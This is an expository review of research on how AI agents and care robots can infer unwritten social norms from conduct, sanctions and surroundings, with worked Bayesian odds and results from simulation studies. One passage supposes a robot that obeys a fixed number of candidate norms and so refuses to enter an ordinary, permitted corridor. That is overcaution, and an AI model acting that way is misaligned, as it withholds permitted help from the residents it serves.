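# Learning Norms by Observation, and the Risks of Relying on Observation Alone

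## What a norm is, and where an observer can find evidence of one

An agent learns norms by observation when it works out a community's unwritten rules from what its members do, how they react to one another and how they leave their surroundings. People do this whenever they start a job or move abroad, and researchers in artificial intelligence would like machines to do it too. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests this ability in simulated communities, introduces the problem with a care home. A new member of staff has to pick up unwritten rules about where to walk without disturbing residents, how people line up when snacks arrive, and when and how someone may change the television channel. A care robot new to the same common room would have to learn these rules from much the same evidence, namely people's conduct, corrections, frowns and reprimands.

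### Locked doors, unused doors and forbidden doors

Suppose the common room has a door, and the robot never sees anyone go through it. The door may be locked. A lock is a physical constraint, which makes an act impossible whatever anyone thinks of it. Or the door may open easily but lead only to a cold corridor that nobody bothers with. In that case the robot has seen a regularity, which is a pattern in what people do, whether or not any rule requires it. Or the corridor may be a handy short cut, but everyone in the home holds that visitors must keep out of it. Only this last case involves a norm, which is a rule that the members of a community share, that classes conduct as acceptable or not, and that they uphold by reacting to violations. Such a reaction is a sanction, meaning any unwelcome consequence that others impose on someone for a violation, from a frown to exclusion from the group.

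A robot that only watches the door cannot distinguish these cases until a visitor tries the handle. The locked door stays shut, the unused door opens without objection, and the forbidden door opens but someone objects. Li and colleagues build the same distinction into their simulated rooms, where walls stop an agent but a forbidden door lets it through and brings a public sanction.

A norm can prohibit, require or permit an action, such as leaving by the garden door. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, by a team of psychologists, philosophers and roboticists, puts these on one scale. It represents a norm as 𝔻(A, C), where A is a type of action, C is a context, and 𝔻 takes a value from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (permitted) to 1 (prescribed). The values in between capture distinctions that English speakers make between what others frown upon and what they forbid, and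 between what they suggest and what they require. Context matters even more. When the team asked people to state the obligations in everyday scenes such as a board room or a jogging path, 95% of the answers were specific to the scene. A newcomer (a learner who has just joined a community) also has to find out whom a norm binds and what happens to those who break it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* (2020). An observer in a classroom who overlooked the difference between teacher and pupils would wrongly conclude that the teacher was breaking the rules.

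Writers disagree about whether the definition of a norm should include sanctions. Li and colleagues include them. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* instead requires that enough members of a community follow an instruction and demand the same of each other. It leaves sanctions out because a community might never have needed any to maintain a norm, and the norm would be no less real. That seems right, and it is compatible with saying that people uphold norms by their reactions, as long as being ready to react is enough. The disagreement matters in practice because an observer can't see a readiness to object until somebody breaks the rule.

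### What people do, what they approve of, and what they expect

Plenty of people put milk in their coffee without demanding that others do the same, but they do demand that others wait in line to order. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) sets out and tests the distinction that social psychologists use to explain this difference. A descriptive norm is what most people in a group do, and an injunctive norm is what people in the group approve or disapprove of. Despite its name, a descriptive norm is only a regularity, and it influences people because they assume that what everyone does is probably sensible. An injunctive norm influences them through the prospect of approval or blame. People easily confuse the two because groups mostly do what they approve of. The two differ in a littered car park, where many people have evidently dropped rubbish although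 most people disapprove of doing so.

In *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri explains social norms by the beliefs that sustain them. On her account, a rule R is a social norm in a population P if a large enough part of P knows that R exists and applies to a type of situation S. These people must also prefer to conform to R in S provided that they believe both that enough others conform (an empirical expectation) and that enough others expect them to conform, and may be prepared to sanction them if they do not (a normative expectation).

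The word "provided" separates social norms from habits that people would keep whatever they expected of others. People in Pittsburgh wear coats in winter and expect each other to, but someone who learned that everyone else had stopped would still wear one because of the cold. Brushing one's teeth is a similar habit. With a social norm, people would stop preferring to conform if they no longer had those expectations. Bicchieri illustrates this with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; a player who defects alone gets 4 and leaves the other with 0. A player who cares only about the payoff will defect, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. A player who follows a norm of cooperation ranks joint cooperation first, then joint defection, then defecting against a cooperator, and finally being the only one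 to cooperate. Among such players, universal cooperation and universal defection are both stable, and which one an observer finds depends on what the players expect of each other.

A norm can therefore exist while nobody visibly obeys it. Bicchieri's example is the Ik, a starving community of hunter-gatherers whom the anthropologist Colin Turnbull described in 1972. They mended leaking roofs at night to avoid offers of help that they would have had to reciprocate, and they hunted alone and in secret to avoid meeting anyone they would have to share with. An observer counting acts of sharing would have found almost none, even though the norm of sharing explains why the Ik were so secretive.

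Bicchieri uses "social norm" only for situations in which self-interest conflicts with a joint benefit. She classes traffic rules as conventions because drivers already want to coordinate. A newcomer has to learn both social norms and conventions, and the wider sense of "norm" includes them both.

### Conduct, sanctions and surroundings

A robot cannot directly observe people's expectations or approval. It has to infer them from three kinds of evidence: what people do, how they react to what others do, and the state in which they leave the place.

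Conduct is the most plentiful evidence of a norm. A stranger who watches a cafeteria for a few minutes can usually tell whether diners clear their own trays. But conduct is better evidence of obligations than of prohibitions, because people who obey a prohibition mostly do nothing an observer could notice. Bicchieri mentions the rules against staring at passers-by and touching people one does not know well, which foreigners tend to learn by breaking them. She adds that an observer cannot tell whether a rule is the reason an act is absent without finding out what people believe and expect.

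Even when there is behavior to observe, it may reflect only what individuals want. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* gives the example of a hot beach where many people eat ice cream and many stand in line for it, but only the line results from a norm. The paper also lists some clues for telling the two apart. People queue in much the same way but eat in many different ways. They also give something up by waiting, since everyone would rather have the ice cream at once. And some acts, such as holding a door, benefit someone other than the person who performs them. These clues make a norm more likely but don't prove that one exists. Winter coats in Pittsburgh are also fairly uniform, and people give up money to buy them, but they may wear them only to keep warm.

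One reprimand can show that people are forbidden to use a door, when weeks of watching can show only that nobody uses it. The force of the reprimand also gives some indication of how much people care. But reprimands are rare where people behave well, so a robot would see few of them in a well-run home, which is where a designer would most like it to learn. Reprimands also mostly concern prohibitions, and people seldom praise mere compliance, such as standing in line. An observer also has to work out what a reprimand was for. If a nurse snaps at a visitor whose hand is on the door, the nurse may object to the use of the door, the noise or the hour.

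Researchers call the skill this requires normative competence. It is the ability to detect sanctions, trace them to the conduct that caused them, and adjust one's own conduct accordingly, which includes knowing when to sanction others. Li and colleagues take this definition from earlier work by Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of their paper. The skill differs from recognising manners from a textbook, because a community's rules may be local, recent or arbitrary.

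Surroundings can provide evidence of a norm even after the people have left. Cialdini and his co-authors tested how surroundings affect littering in a hospital car park. They either littered the floor heavily or cleaned it, put a handbill on every windscreen, and watched what 139 returning visitors did with theirs. When the floor was littered, 41% dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 11% when it was clean. In a later experiment with 127 visitors, there was always plenty of litter on the floor, but for some visitors the experimenters had swept it into three piles. Among visitors who had just watched a stranger drop a handbill, which drew their attention to the floor, 45% littered when the rubbish was scattered and 18% when it was in piles. Without the stranger's handbill, the figures were 33% and 29%, too close to tell apart. Litter on the floor is evidence of what people do,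 and sweeping it into piles adds evidence that someone disapproves.

The idea for the piles came from an accident during the first experiment. On a windy day, the litter blew into a neat line against a wall, and almost none of the visitors who then saw someone drop a handbill dropped their own, apparently because they thought someone had swept the litter there. The state of a place is evidence of a norm only if the observer guesses correctly what produced it. Bicchieri describes the same error about private conduct. People who see few teenage pregnancies may conclude that a norm against sex before marriage still holds, when couples are in fact using contraception.

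Small traces are even harder to interpret. In the 1990 experiments, a single piece of watermelon rind on an otherwise clean floor reduced littering from 10.7% to 3.6%. Cialdini and colleagues' explanation was that the rind drew attention to how clean the rest of the floor was. FORRT's *Social Norms*, a chapter from an open-science teaching project, reports a 2021 replication by Bergquist and colleagues. Clean or dirty surroundings again influenced people, but a single piece of litter could lead them to litter too.

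Signs and records can also be evidence of a norm. A notice is the most direct evidence, and its wording can show how strongly someone means it. But people post or say aloud only a few of the rules they follow, and no notice covers every circumstance in which it might or might not apply. A written rule also doesn't guarantee that people follow it. Bicchieri imagines a country where the law forbids bribing officials and many citizens personally condemn it, yet bribery is widespread and people tolerate it.

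### Why a designer would want a machine to learn this way

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) argues that a robot's designer could not simply write down the rules instead of having the robot learn them by observation. The argument draws on the economics and law of contracts. Economists call a contract complete if it specifies what an agent receives for every action in every state of the world. In reinforcement learning, where a machine learns to maximise a numerical score, the designer writes a reward function that is supposed to specify the reward for every action in every state.

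People rarely write complete contracts. They fail to foresee some circumstances, and they leave out others because planning and drafting for them isn't worth the effort, because a court couldn't verify what happened, or because they prefer to wait until they know more. Even an order for 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday, at $200, leaves out what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. Designers of reward functions face similar obstacles, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield treat a faulty reward function as normal rather than as a mistake better engineers would avoid.

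Incomplete contracts still work because people fill the gaps from norms that both sides know. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield illustrate this with a case from earlier work on AI safety. A robot earns reward for carrying boxes across a room. When a vase stands in its path, the robot knocks it over, because the reward function contains no term for vases. A person paid only per box would walk around the vase. She understands that her contract has an implied term about breakage, and that she could lose money, her job, her reputation or her peace of mind by ignoring it. If she were unsure, she could turn to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call a classification institution, which is whatever a group uses to determine which conduct is punishable, such as a court, an elder, a posted rule or shared custom.

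Adding a penalty for broken vases would not solve the problem. The boxes might contain equipment for trauma patients, in which case nobody would care about the vase. Or the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it would anger the gods and hinder their recovery. A general instruction to disturb as little as possible fails in the same cases. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that building a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract. They propose instead that designers build machines that predict what the community will condemn and count that prediction as a cost.

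They offer this as a conjecture and a research programme, and report no machine that does it. They also acknowledge a weakness in the analogy. The hired carrier has a livelihood to lose, but penalties of that sort are hard to transfer to a robot, so its designer has to supply the aversion. The argument does establish that some source outside the reward function has to fill the gaps. Watching people is an attractive source because learning by trial and error would have the robot experiment on residents. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* concludes that watching is not enough, and recommends a starting stock of norms that the robot then updates by observing and asking.

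The care robot's designer still has to ask whether the robot can recover the norm from such evidence, a task researchers call norm identification, and whether it should then follow the norm. Identifying a norm correctly doesn't settle whether to follow it, because people can enforce bad rules. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, many norms are inefficient and even widely unpopular. In a home where the staff punish residents for complaining, a robot might identify the rule correctly and, by following it, help keep the residents quiet.

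## Calculating from conduct and sanctions whether a norm exists

A robot that watches the common room for a week collects a log of who went where, in what order, and who reprimanded whom. To identify norms, it needs a procedure that turns this log into a list of rules. Researchers have mostly developed such procedures in simulated societies, where software agents visit a park or travel along a road network. The experimenter sets the rules and can check a learner's conclusions against them. The older procedures each rely on one part of the log, and each makes different errors. A later method uses probability theory to combine two parts.

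### Counting what is common

In the simplest procedure, the learner concludes that A is the norm if people in some context do A more often than B. *A Bayesian Approach to Norm Identification* (Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues, 2016) attributes a procedure of this kind to *Normal = Normative?* (Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2009), adding that its learner also draws on commands, value judgements and assertions. The abstract of *Normal = Normative?*, however, describes agents with a built-in module for recognising norms. These agents can form new beliefs about what is required "irrespective of the most frequent actions", for instance after a barrier has stopped them from moving between social settings. The two accounts are compatible if the learner counts what others say as well as what they do.

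Counting actions alone cannot distinguish between locked, unused and forbidden doors, because the count is zero for all three. It would also lead a learner to mistake wearing winter coats for a norm and to miss the Ik's norm of sharing. Counting what people say avoids some of these errors, but only if the learner can already recognise a command or a judgement. Cranefield and colleagues object that a newcomer may have no prior idea of what the norms are or why someone is in trouble. This objection is weaker for a learner that understands the language, but such a learner still misses any rule that nobody states.

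### Looking back from a sanction

If someone in a park shouts at a visitor, the visitor has probably done something that people there object to. *Identifying prohibition norms in agent societies* (Savarimuthu, Cranefield and colleagues, 2013) builds a learner on this idea. The learner uses association rule mining, which finds things that tend to occur together in large sets of records, such as nappies and beer bought in the same shopping trip. The procedure is called Prohibition Norm Identification and succeeds an earlier algorithm, Candidate Norm Inference.

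The learner recognises certain acts, such as yelling or shaking one's head, as sanctions, but it doesn't know in advance what they are for. Each time it sees a sanction, it records the sequence of the offender's last few acts. It then calculates the share of these sequences in which each act appears. If an act's share reaches a chosen threshold, the act becomes a candidate norm, a possible norm that the learner is still testing. Finally, the learner tests pairs and triples of the acts that passed, because people may object only to a particular order of acts or to a repetition.

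The paper works through an example with ten sanctions in a park where visitors can eat, litter or move about. Before each sanction, the visitor had eaten and littered within the last three acts, and in four cases had also moved. A threshold of 50% rules out moving but leaves four candidates: eating, littering, eating and then littering, and littering and then eating. Raising the threshold to 100% removes only the last of these. The learner still can't tell whether people object to eating or to littering, and more sanctions of the same kind would not help. Savarimuthu and colleagues therefore have the learner ask a nearby agent about each candidate in turn.

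The difficulty arises because the learner examines only sequences that ended in a sanction. Some visitors presumably eat, use a bin and hear no complaint. Their conduct is the best evidence that eating is allowed, but the calculation leaves it out. To learn an obligation, the learner has to consider such unsanctioned cases, because the sanction is caused by something that did not happen. For example, to find out why a waiter shouted at a customer, a learner has to compare that customer's meal with meals that ended without shouting and notice that this customer left no tip.

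Looking back from a sanction also fails if the sanction is delayed or can't be observed. Savarimuthu and colleagues mention a speeding ticket that arrives two days after the offence, when the learner may have already discarded the relevant part of its log. They also mention a loss of reputation, which happens in other people's minds.

The method can also lead an agent to drop a norm that everyone obeys. In one simulation, the agents who punished eating and littering left one of four societies at around the 440th and 463rd time steps. By the 560th, no agent in that society held either norm. Dropping the norms was reasonable there because nobody still enforced them. But Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that sanctions also stop when everyone accepts and obeys a norm. A learner that then drops the norm may discover its mistake only when someone sanctions it.

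### Noting what people always reach or always avoid

*Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020; first presented at a workshop in 2013) describes a method that needs no sanctions. The learner starts with a library of plans for reaching different goals, such as the possible routes on a map. When it sees someone travel, it works out where that person is going and generates the other routes there. A step that appears in every observed journey to that place may be obligatory, and a step that appears only in the alternatives may be prohibited. For example, if travellers from Aberdeen to Paris could change in London but never do, the learner lists "do not pass through London" as a candidate norm.

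The basic method can't handle violations. Its list of possible obligations starts with every conceivable one and only shrinks, so a single traveller who skips an obligatory stop removes that obligation for good. Likewise, a single traveller who changes in London rules out a prohibition on changing there. A second version keeps two tallies for each possible norm, one of the observations that fit it and one of those that conflict with it, and accepts the norm if their ratio exceeds a threshold. Cranefield and colleagues, who include Oren and Meneguzzi, later judged that this version needs too much memory for any domain of reasonable size.

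A larger problem is that people avoid places for many reasons. After only a few journeys, much of the map will, by chance, look either compulsory or forbidden. Oren and Meneguzzi report that this happened when they tried an earlier implementation on a simulated road network. Travellers may also all pass through a town because it is on the only road, or avoid a road because it costs more. And if every road to a village is forbidden, the village will look forbidden too, although this error is harmless because a law-abiding traveller could not get there anyway. Oren and Meneguzzi suggest that some of the false obligations may be informal conventions, which people follow because they have no choice or because they benefit. These are only regularities, and the method cannot distinguish them from norms.

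### Weighing each candidate against "no norm"

Cranefield and colleagues' method uses both sanctions and avoidance, and replaces the thresholds with probabilities. For each candidate norm, the learner calculates how much more probable its observations would be if the norm existed than if there were no norms.

The learner first needs a list of candidate norms. Cranefield and colleagues represent the world as a network of points, called nodes, and a person's conduct as a path from one node to another. They write norms in temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. In this language, ◇ means "eventually", ○ means "at the next step", ¬ means "not", and ○⊤ means that there is a next step, so the path has not ended. A norm can take six forms, in which n is the node the norm is about and c is a node that triggers the norm.

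| Norm | Formula | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| eventually(n) | ◇n | The path must include n |
| never(n) | ¬◇n | The path must not include n |
| next(c, n) | (c ∧ ○⊤) → ○n | After c, the next node must be n |
| not next(c, n) | (c ∧ ○⊤) → ¬○n | After c, the next node must not be n |
| eventually(c, n) | (c ∧ ○⊤) → ○◇n | After c, the path must reach n at some point |
| never(c, n) | (c ∧ ○⊤) → ¬○◇n | After c, the path must not reach n at any point |

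The researchers filled in these forms with the nodes of the network and tested every norm that resulted.

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives the posterior odds. These state how many times more probable one hypothesis is than another once the evidence is counted. For an observation D:

odds after D = odds before D × p(D | norm) ÷ p(D | no norm)

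Here p(D | norm) is the probability of observing D if the norm exists. The learner reapplies the rule after each new observation, starting from the odds it last calculated.

Cranefield and colleagues use odds because the more familiar version of Bayes' theorem needs a complete list of hypotheses of which exactly one is true. Norms do not form such a list, since several can hold at once and two can have the same effect. For example, if every route from a to d goes through b or c, forbidding the move from a to b has the same effect as requiring the move from a to c. Using odds, they can compare one candidate norm with "no norm" without considering the other candidates.

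The learner calculates the probability of an observation in two parts, one for sanctions and one for conduct. The sanction part uses three probabilities: u, that someone reprimands a person at any step for reasons unrelated to any norm, such as malice or a private grudge; v, that someone notices a violation; and s, that whoever notices it reacts. Cranefield and colleagues set u to 0.01 and both v and s to 0.99 in their experiments, which gives the following probabilities for each step of a path.

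| | Someone reacts | Nobody reacts |
|---|---|---|
| The step violates the norm | u + (1 − u)vs = 0.980 | (1 − u)(1 − vs) = 0.020 |
| The step does not violate the norm | u = 0.01 | 1 − u = 0.99 |

If there are no norms, no step can violate one, so only the bottom row applies. The learner multiplies the probabilities for all the steps of the path.

The conduct part needs a model of how people choose what to do. In the model, a person with a goal first decides whether to comply with the norm. Someone who decides to comply picks at random among the plans that reach the goal without violating it. Someone who does not comply picks at random among all the plans that reach the goal, and so may still end up on a permitted path by chance. If r is the compliance rate, the share of occasions on which people choose to follow the norm, then:

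p(path | norm) = r × (share of permitted plans that contain the path) + (1 − r) × (share of all plans that contain the path)

If there is no norm, the probability is the share of all plans that contain the path. The formula can include weights that make some plans more probable than others, but Cranefield and colleagues weighted all plans equally. If no permitted plan reaches the goal, the first term is zero, on the assumption that a compliant person would have given up.

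### Two doors

Suppose visitors can leave the common room by a left or a right door, both equally convenient, and the robot is considering the candidate norm "never use the left door". It starts with odds of 0.5, as in the experiments, so the norm is initially half as probable as no norm. Suppose also that the compliance rate is 0.9.

If the norm exists, 90% of visitors decide to comply and use the right door. The other 10% choose at random, so half of them also use it. The robot should therefore see 95% of visitors leave by the right door and 5% by the left. Without a norm, it should see 50% leave by each. Combining these percentages with the sanction probabilities gives the factor by which each kind of exit changes the odds that the norm exists.

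| What the robot sees | Factor from conduct | Factor from sanctions | Effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right door, no reprimand | 0.95 ÷ 0.5 = 1.9 | 0.99 ÷ 0.99 = 1 | Multiplies them by 1.9 |
| Left door, reprimand | 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.980 ÷ 0.01 = 98 | Multiplies them by about 9.8 |
| Left door, no reprimand | 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 0.1 | 0.020 ÷ 0.99 = 0.02 | Divides them by about 500 |

One exit through the right door is weak evidence of a norm, but ten in a row raise the odds that one exists to 0.5 × 1.9¹⁰, or about 307 to 1. If an eleventh visitor then uses the left door and a nurse objects, the odds rise to about 3,000 to 1. If nobody objects, they fall to about 0.6 to 1, close to the initial 0.5 to 1. The violation itself is evidence against a norm, since violations are rare where norms exist, but the reprimand is stronger evidence for one.

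These figures depend heavily on the numbers the designer supplies. With a compliance rate of 0.5, each right-door exit multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and ten of them give odds of about 29 to 1. With a compliance rate of 1, each right-door exit doubles the odds, but a single left-door exit reduces them to zero, which is the weakness of Oren and Meneguzzi's basic method. An unpunished exit lowers the odds less when people react less reliably. If staff reprimand only half of the violations they notice, it divides the odds by about 20 instead of 500. The calculation also assumes that staff treat all offenders alike and that one compliance rate fits the whole community.

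The formula also confirms that conduct is better evidence of obligations than of prohibitions. Suppose the room has ten equally convenient doors. An exit by the right door has a probability of 0.91 under the norm "always use the right door" and 0.1 without it, so each such exit multiplies the norm's odds by 9.1. For the norm "never use the left door", an exit by any of the other nine doors multiplies the odds by only 1.1, and ten such exits would leave the robot with odds of about 1.3 to 1.

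The method can separate eating from littering in the park because it considers visitors who ate and heard no complaint. With the sanction probabilities above, each such visitor reduces the odds of "never eat" by a factor of about 50, even if the learner ignores the conduct part. But the method assumes that a sanction comes immediately after the step that caused it. In some of the ten park sequences, the visitor moved on before anyone objected, so the learner would attribute the objection to the moving. Event mining can handle a short delay because it looks back over several acts.

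Odds of 307 to 1 compare the norm only with the absence of any norm, and other explanations might fit the log equally well. With two doors, "always use the right door" is the same rule in different words and would also reach 307 to 1. Two doors are also seldom equally convenient, and if the right one is handier, visitors will favour it without any rule. Reprimands can have other explanations too. If a nurse snaps at a visitor at the left door for making a noise, the odds of "never use the left door" still rise almost tenfold, because under the "no norm" hypothesis every reprimand is a one-in-a-hundred accident. The calculation accounts for the noise only if the designer includes a hypothesis about it in the list.

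### How well the method did in a test

Cranefield and colleagues tested the method on a randomly generated network of 35 nodes, where seven norms governed a simulated traveller. The learner watched the traveller's journeys and then planned journeys of its own. The researchers repeated each experiment 50 times and averaged the results.

The learner was judged by its conduct, not by the wording of the norms it inferred, because differently worded norms can have the same effect. Precision was the share of the learner's journeys that complied with the true norms, so a learner that ignores all norms scores poorly on it. Recall was the share of the journeys allowed under the true norms that the learner was willing to make, which is low if the learner treats nearly everything as prohibited.

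The researchers compared the method with event mining and plan recognition on up to 20 journeys with visible sanctions. They varied the probability of violation, which is the probability that the traveller ignored the norms on a given journey. After 20 journeys, precision and recall were as follows.

| Probability of violation | Bayesian method | Event mining | Plan recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
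| 1% | 65% and 96% | 45% and 5% | 0% and 0% |
| 30% | 67% and 85% | 5% and 1% | 0% and 0% |
| 60% | 62% and 81% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |
| 100% | 57% and 74% | 0% and 0% | 0% and 0% |

When the traveller ignored the norms on every journey, its choice of route contained no information about them. The learner had only the sanctions to learn from, but it still did far better than the competing methods.

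Cranefield and colleagues attribute the rival methods' failure to inferring too many norms, which left the learner so restricted that it rejected every journey the true norms allowed. This explanation fits plan recognition, which had inferred about 25 norms by the 20th journey at 30% violations, compared with 18 for the Bayesian method. It fits event mining less well, because event mining had inferred only about 16, so at least some of its norms must have been wrong. The Bayesian figure stayed at or just below 18 in every condition, which suggests that the researchers had set it in advance.

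The test also favoured the Bayesian method. The true norms were written in that method's own temporal language, and Cranefield and colleagues acknowledge that the rival methods might not have been able to express some of them. They reply that the comparison is still valid because it judges the learner by its conduct, but a method that can't express a norm will also have trouble obeying it. The simulated traveller chose its routes by the procedure that the conduct formula assumes, which no real visitor would do. In describing the comparison, Cranefield and colleagues also don't mention the step in which an agent using event mining asks another agent to confirm its candidate norms, which Savarimuthu and colleagues relied on to remove the wrong ones.

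Even with these advantages, the learner's precision was 67%, so a third of its journeys broke a rule. At 1% violations, the lowest rate, its recall rose from 43% after one journey to 96% after 20, but its precision rose only from 63% to 65%. The learner therefore mostly found out what was allowed in that society and made little progress in learning what was forbidden.

Sanctions helped most where violations were common. In a separate experiment with 30% violations, they improved the learner's precision but lowered its recall. Cranefield and colleagues suspect that reprimands unrelated to any norm had led the learner to avoid some permitted routes.

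### Which candidates to obey

Cranefield and colleagues describe two policies for using the odds to decide which norms to obey. The learner can obey a fixed number of the most likely candidates, even if some of them are less probable than no norm, or it can obey only the candidates with odds above 1. Their experiments used the first policy, which they call conservative because the learner may avoid things it is allowed to do.

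Under the first policy, the prior odds don't matter if they are the same for every candidate, because they don't change the ranking. But a learner told to obey the top 18 candidates will adopt 18 norms even in a community that has none. A care robot might then refuse to enter an ordinary corridor because "never enter the corridor" ranked 18th.

The second policy avoids this, but its result depends on the prior odds, and the method doesn't determine which prior odds are right. If the robot starts with odds of 0.5 for the candidate norm "never use the left door", two right-door exits raise the odds above 1. If it starts with odds of 0.01, that takes eight exits.

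The better policy depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Keeping out of a permitted corridor does little harm if there is another way round, so a robot can obey prohibitions that may not exist. The harm is greater if the corridor is the only way to reach a resident who needs help.

### Norms with exceptions

The 2016 method considers one norm at a time and requires a list of all the candidates beforehand. Both restrictions are awkward for rules like "put the cups on the trolley after supper, except the glass ones", which combine an obligation with an exception and can be extended without limit. *Identifying Norms from Observation Using MCMC Sampling* (Cranefield and Dhiman, 2021) replaces the list with a grammar, a set of rules for building norms out of smaller parts.

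The grammar can generate an obligation, a prohibition, either one with a permission that makes an exception to it, or the statement that there is no norm. The prior probability of an expression is the product of the probabilities of the grammar rules used to build it. "No norm" has a prior probability of 0.5. Long conditions are less probable than short ones, and a norm about one particular colour is less probable than a norm about any colour.

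The grammar generates infinitely many expressions, so the learner can't test them all. It searches among them with Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which explores a large set of possibilities by a random walk. The learner starts with a random expression and replaces a random part of it with a newly generated one. If the prior probability and the observations support the new expression better than the old one, after a correction for how the proposal was generated, the learner moves to it. If they support it less well, the learner may still move to it, but with a lower probability, which prevents the search from getting stuck too early. After enough steps, the share of time the walk spends on each expression should approximate that expression's posterior probability. Cranefield and Dhiman also reduce the chances of expressions that explain the observations no better than "no norm" does.

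One test of the method used a simulated robot arm that clears coloured blocks from part of a table and puts them down in any of three zones. The hidden norm had two parts. After the robot put a red block in zone 1, it had to put the next block in zone 2, but it was always allowed to put square blocks in zone 3. The share of runs in which the robot ignored the norm ranged from 0 to 55%, with three trials at each level. Up to about 25%, the expression with the highest posterior probability was the true norm or one with the same effect. At higher levels, "no norm" was sometimes the most probable. A learner that obeyed the expression its search had visited most often, rather than the most probable one, had precision between 77% and 98% and recall between 88% and 98% across all levels.

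Cranefield and Dhiman also repeated the 2016 test, in which the learner chose among 1,932 candidates. The new method, which can also express conditions and exceptions, did only modestly worse than the old one. At 1% violations, it had slightly higher precision (68% against 65%) but lower recall (90% against 96%). At 30%, it was about 7% worse on precision and 5% worse on recall, but still did far better than event mining and plan recognition.

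The search was good at finding a well-supported norm, but the time it spent on each expression did not reliably measure how probable that norm was. Cranefield and Dhiman ran ten random walks in each trial and used a standard statistic to check whether the walks had settled on the same distribution. The statistic should fall towards 1 as the walks get longer, but it rose from 1.05 to 1.24. The learner also had to know, or have estimated accurately, how often the robot ignored the norm, and a newcomer to a care home would not have that figure.

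## Separating a shared rule from what individuals want

The calculation for the two doors assumed that visitors found both equally convenient. Suppose instead that the right door leads to the car park, so 95% of visitors would use it even without a rule. If the norm "never use the left door" exists and 90% of visitors decide to comply, the robot should expect 99.5% to leave by the right door (the 90% who comply plus 95% of the rest). Without the norm, it should expect 95%. Each right-door exit therefore multiplies the odds that the norm exists by only 0.995 ÷ 0.95, or about 1.05, and ten in a row raise those odds from 0.5 to about 0.8. With equally convenient doors, the same ten exits raised them to 307. The robot would need about 139 exits to become that confident.

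The visitors behave the same way in both cases, and only the assumption about what they want has changed. A reprimand at the left door is as strong evidence of a norm as before, because its strength as evidence doesn't depend on how many people like the right door. But where nobody reprimands anyone, the robot can't tell whether people avoid the left door because of a norm or because they dislike it, unless it knows something about their desires. It can't simply estimate those desires from its log, because a log that contains only right-door exits fits a universal preference for the right door as well as it fits the norm.

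### Desires differ, but norms are shared

Differences between people can help an observer tell a shared rule from individual desires. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, propose that people think of desires as belonging to individuals and of norms as constraints on everyone in the same setting. In their example, a visitor to a foreign cafeteria sees a diner carry a tray to the far end of the room. The diner may like returning trays, or a rule may require it.

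Seeing more diners return their trays strengthens the evidence for a rule. Suppose, for illustration, that one diner in five would return a tray without any rule, and that nine in ten would decide to comply with a rule if there was one. The probability that a diner returns a tray is then 0.92 with the rule (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2) and 0.2 without it, so seeing one diner do it multiplies the odds that the rule exists by 4.6. That is weak evidence, since this diner may just be tidy. Seeing ten diners in a row do it multiplies the odds by 4.6¹⁰, more than four million, because without a rule all ten would have to share an unusual taste by coincidence.

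Shared behavior points to a norm only if people's desires are independent of each other and the behavior goes against what most of them want. Wearing a winter coat in Pittsburgh meets neither condition, because everyone there is cold and wants to be warm. A learner therefore has to know what is in people's self-interest before it can infer a norm from their behavior.

Tan and Ong tested whether people reason in this way by asking 200 American participants about two short stories. In one, Bailey finishes a meal and leaves the tray on the table, and Casey, who was watching, can either ask Bailey to return it or say nothing. In the other, Avery drops some crumpled paper in the street, and Darcy can object. For each story, some participants estimated the inputs to the calculation, such as how likely the norm was beforehand and how likely someone was to comply without wanting to. Others estimated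 how likely the norm was after seeing what Bailey or Casey did. The researchers put the first set of estimates into Bayes' theorem and compared the results with the second set.

Participants thought the norm was less likely to exist after someone broke it, and more likely again after the onlooker objected. Tan and Ong compared several models of how norms and desires produce behaviour. The table gives the correlation between each model's predictions and the participants' judgements, where 1 would be a perfect match.

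| Model | Trays | Littering |
|---|---|---|
| Norms affect desires, and both affect conduct | 0.944 | 0.934 |
| Norms and desires affect conduct independently | 0.974 | 0.887 |
| Norms affect conduct only through desires | 0.981 | 0.828 |
| Desires only | 0.944 | 0.772 |
| Norms only | 0.384 | 0.461 |

Tan and Ong favour the model in the top row. It has the highest average over the two stories and matches participants' judgments about the separate quantities. Participants thought that a norm changes what people want to do and also makes them more likely to comply regardless of what they want. The evidence from the trays supports the model less, since there it did no better than the model without norms. If the model describes people correctly, a learner can't treat desires and norms as wholly separate causes. People who have grown up with a rule may come to want what it requires, and then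 their compliance will no longer look like a sacrifice.

The experiment leaves the central idea partly untested. Each story had one actor and one onlooker, so participants combined an act with a reaction but never had to infer anything from many people acting alike. Before anything happened in the story, many participants were already certain that the norm existed, so compliance could do little to raise their estimates. Tan and Ong recommend repeating the test in a setting so unfamiliar that participants have no idea what the norms are. The close match shows only that people's judgements are consistent with each other, and they could be consistent even if people often misidentified norms.

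### A game in which the players believe in norms

Oldenburg and Tan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, turned this idea into a learning procedure for artificial agents. They start from a Markov game, a standard model of several agents acting in the same world. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and the current state and the agents' actions together determine the probability of each next state. Each agent also receives its own reward, which represents what that agent wants.

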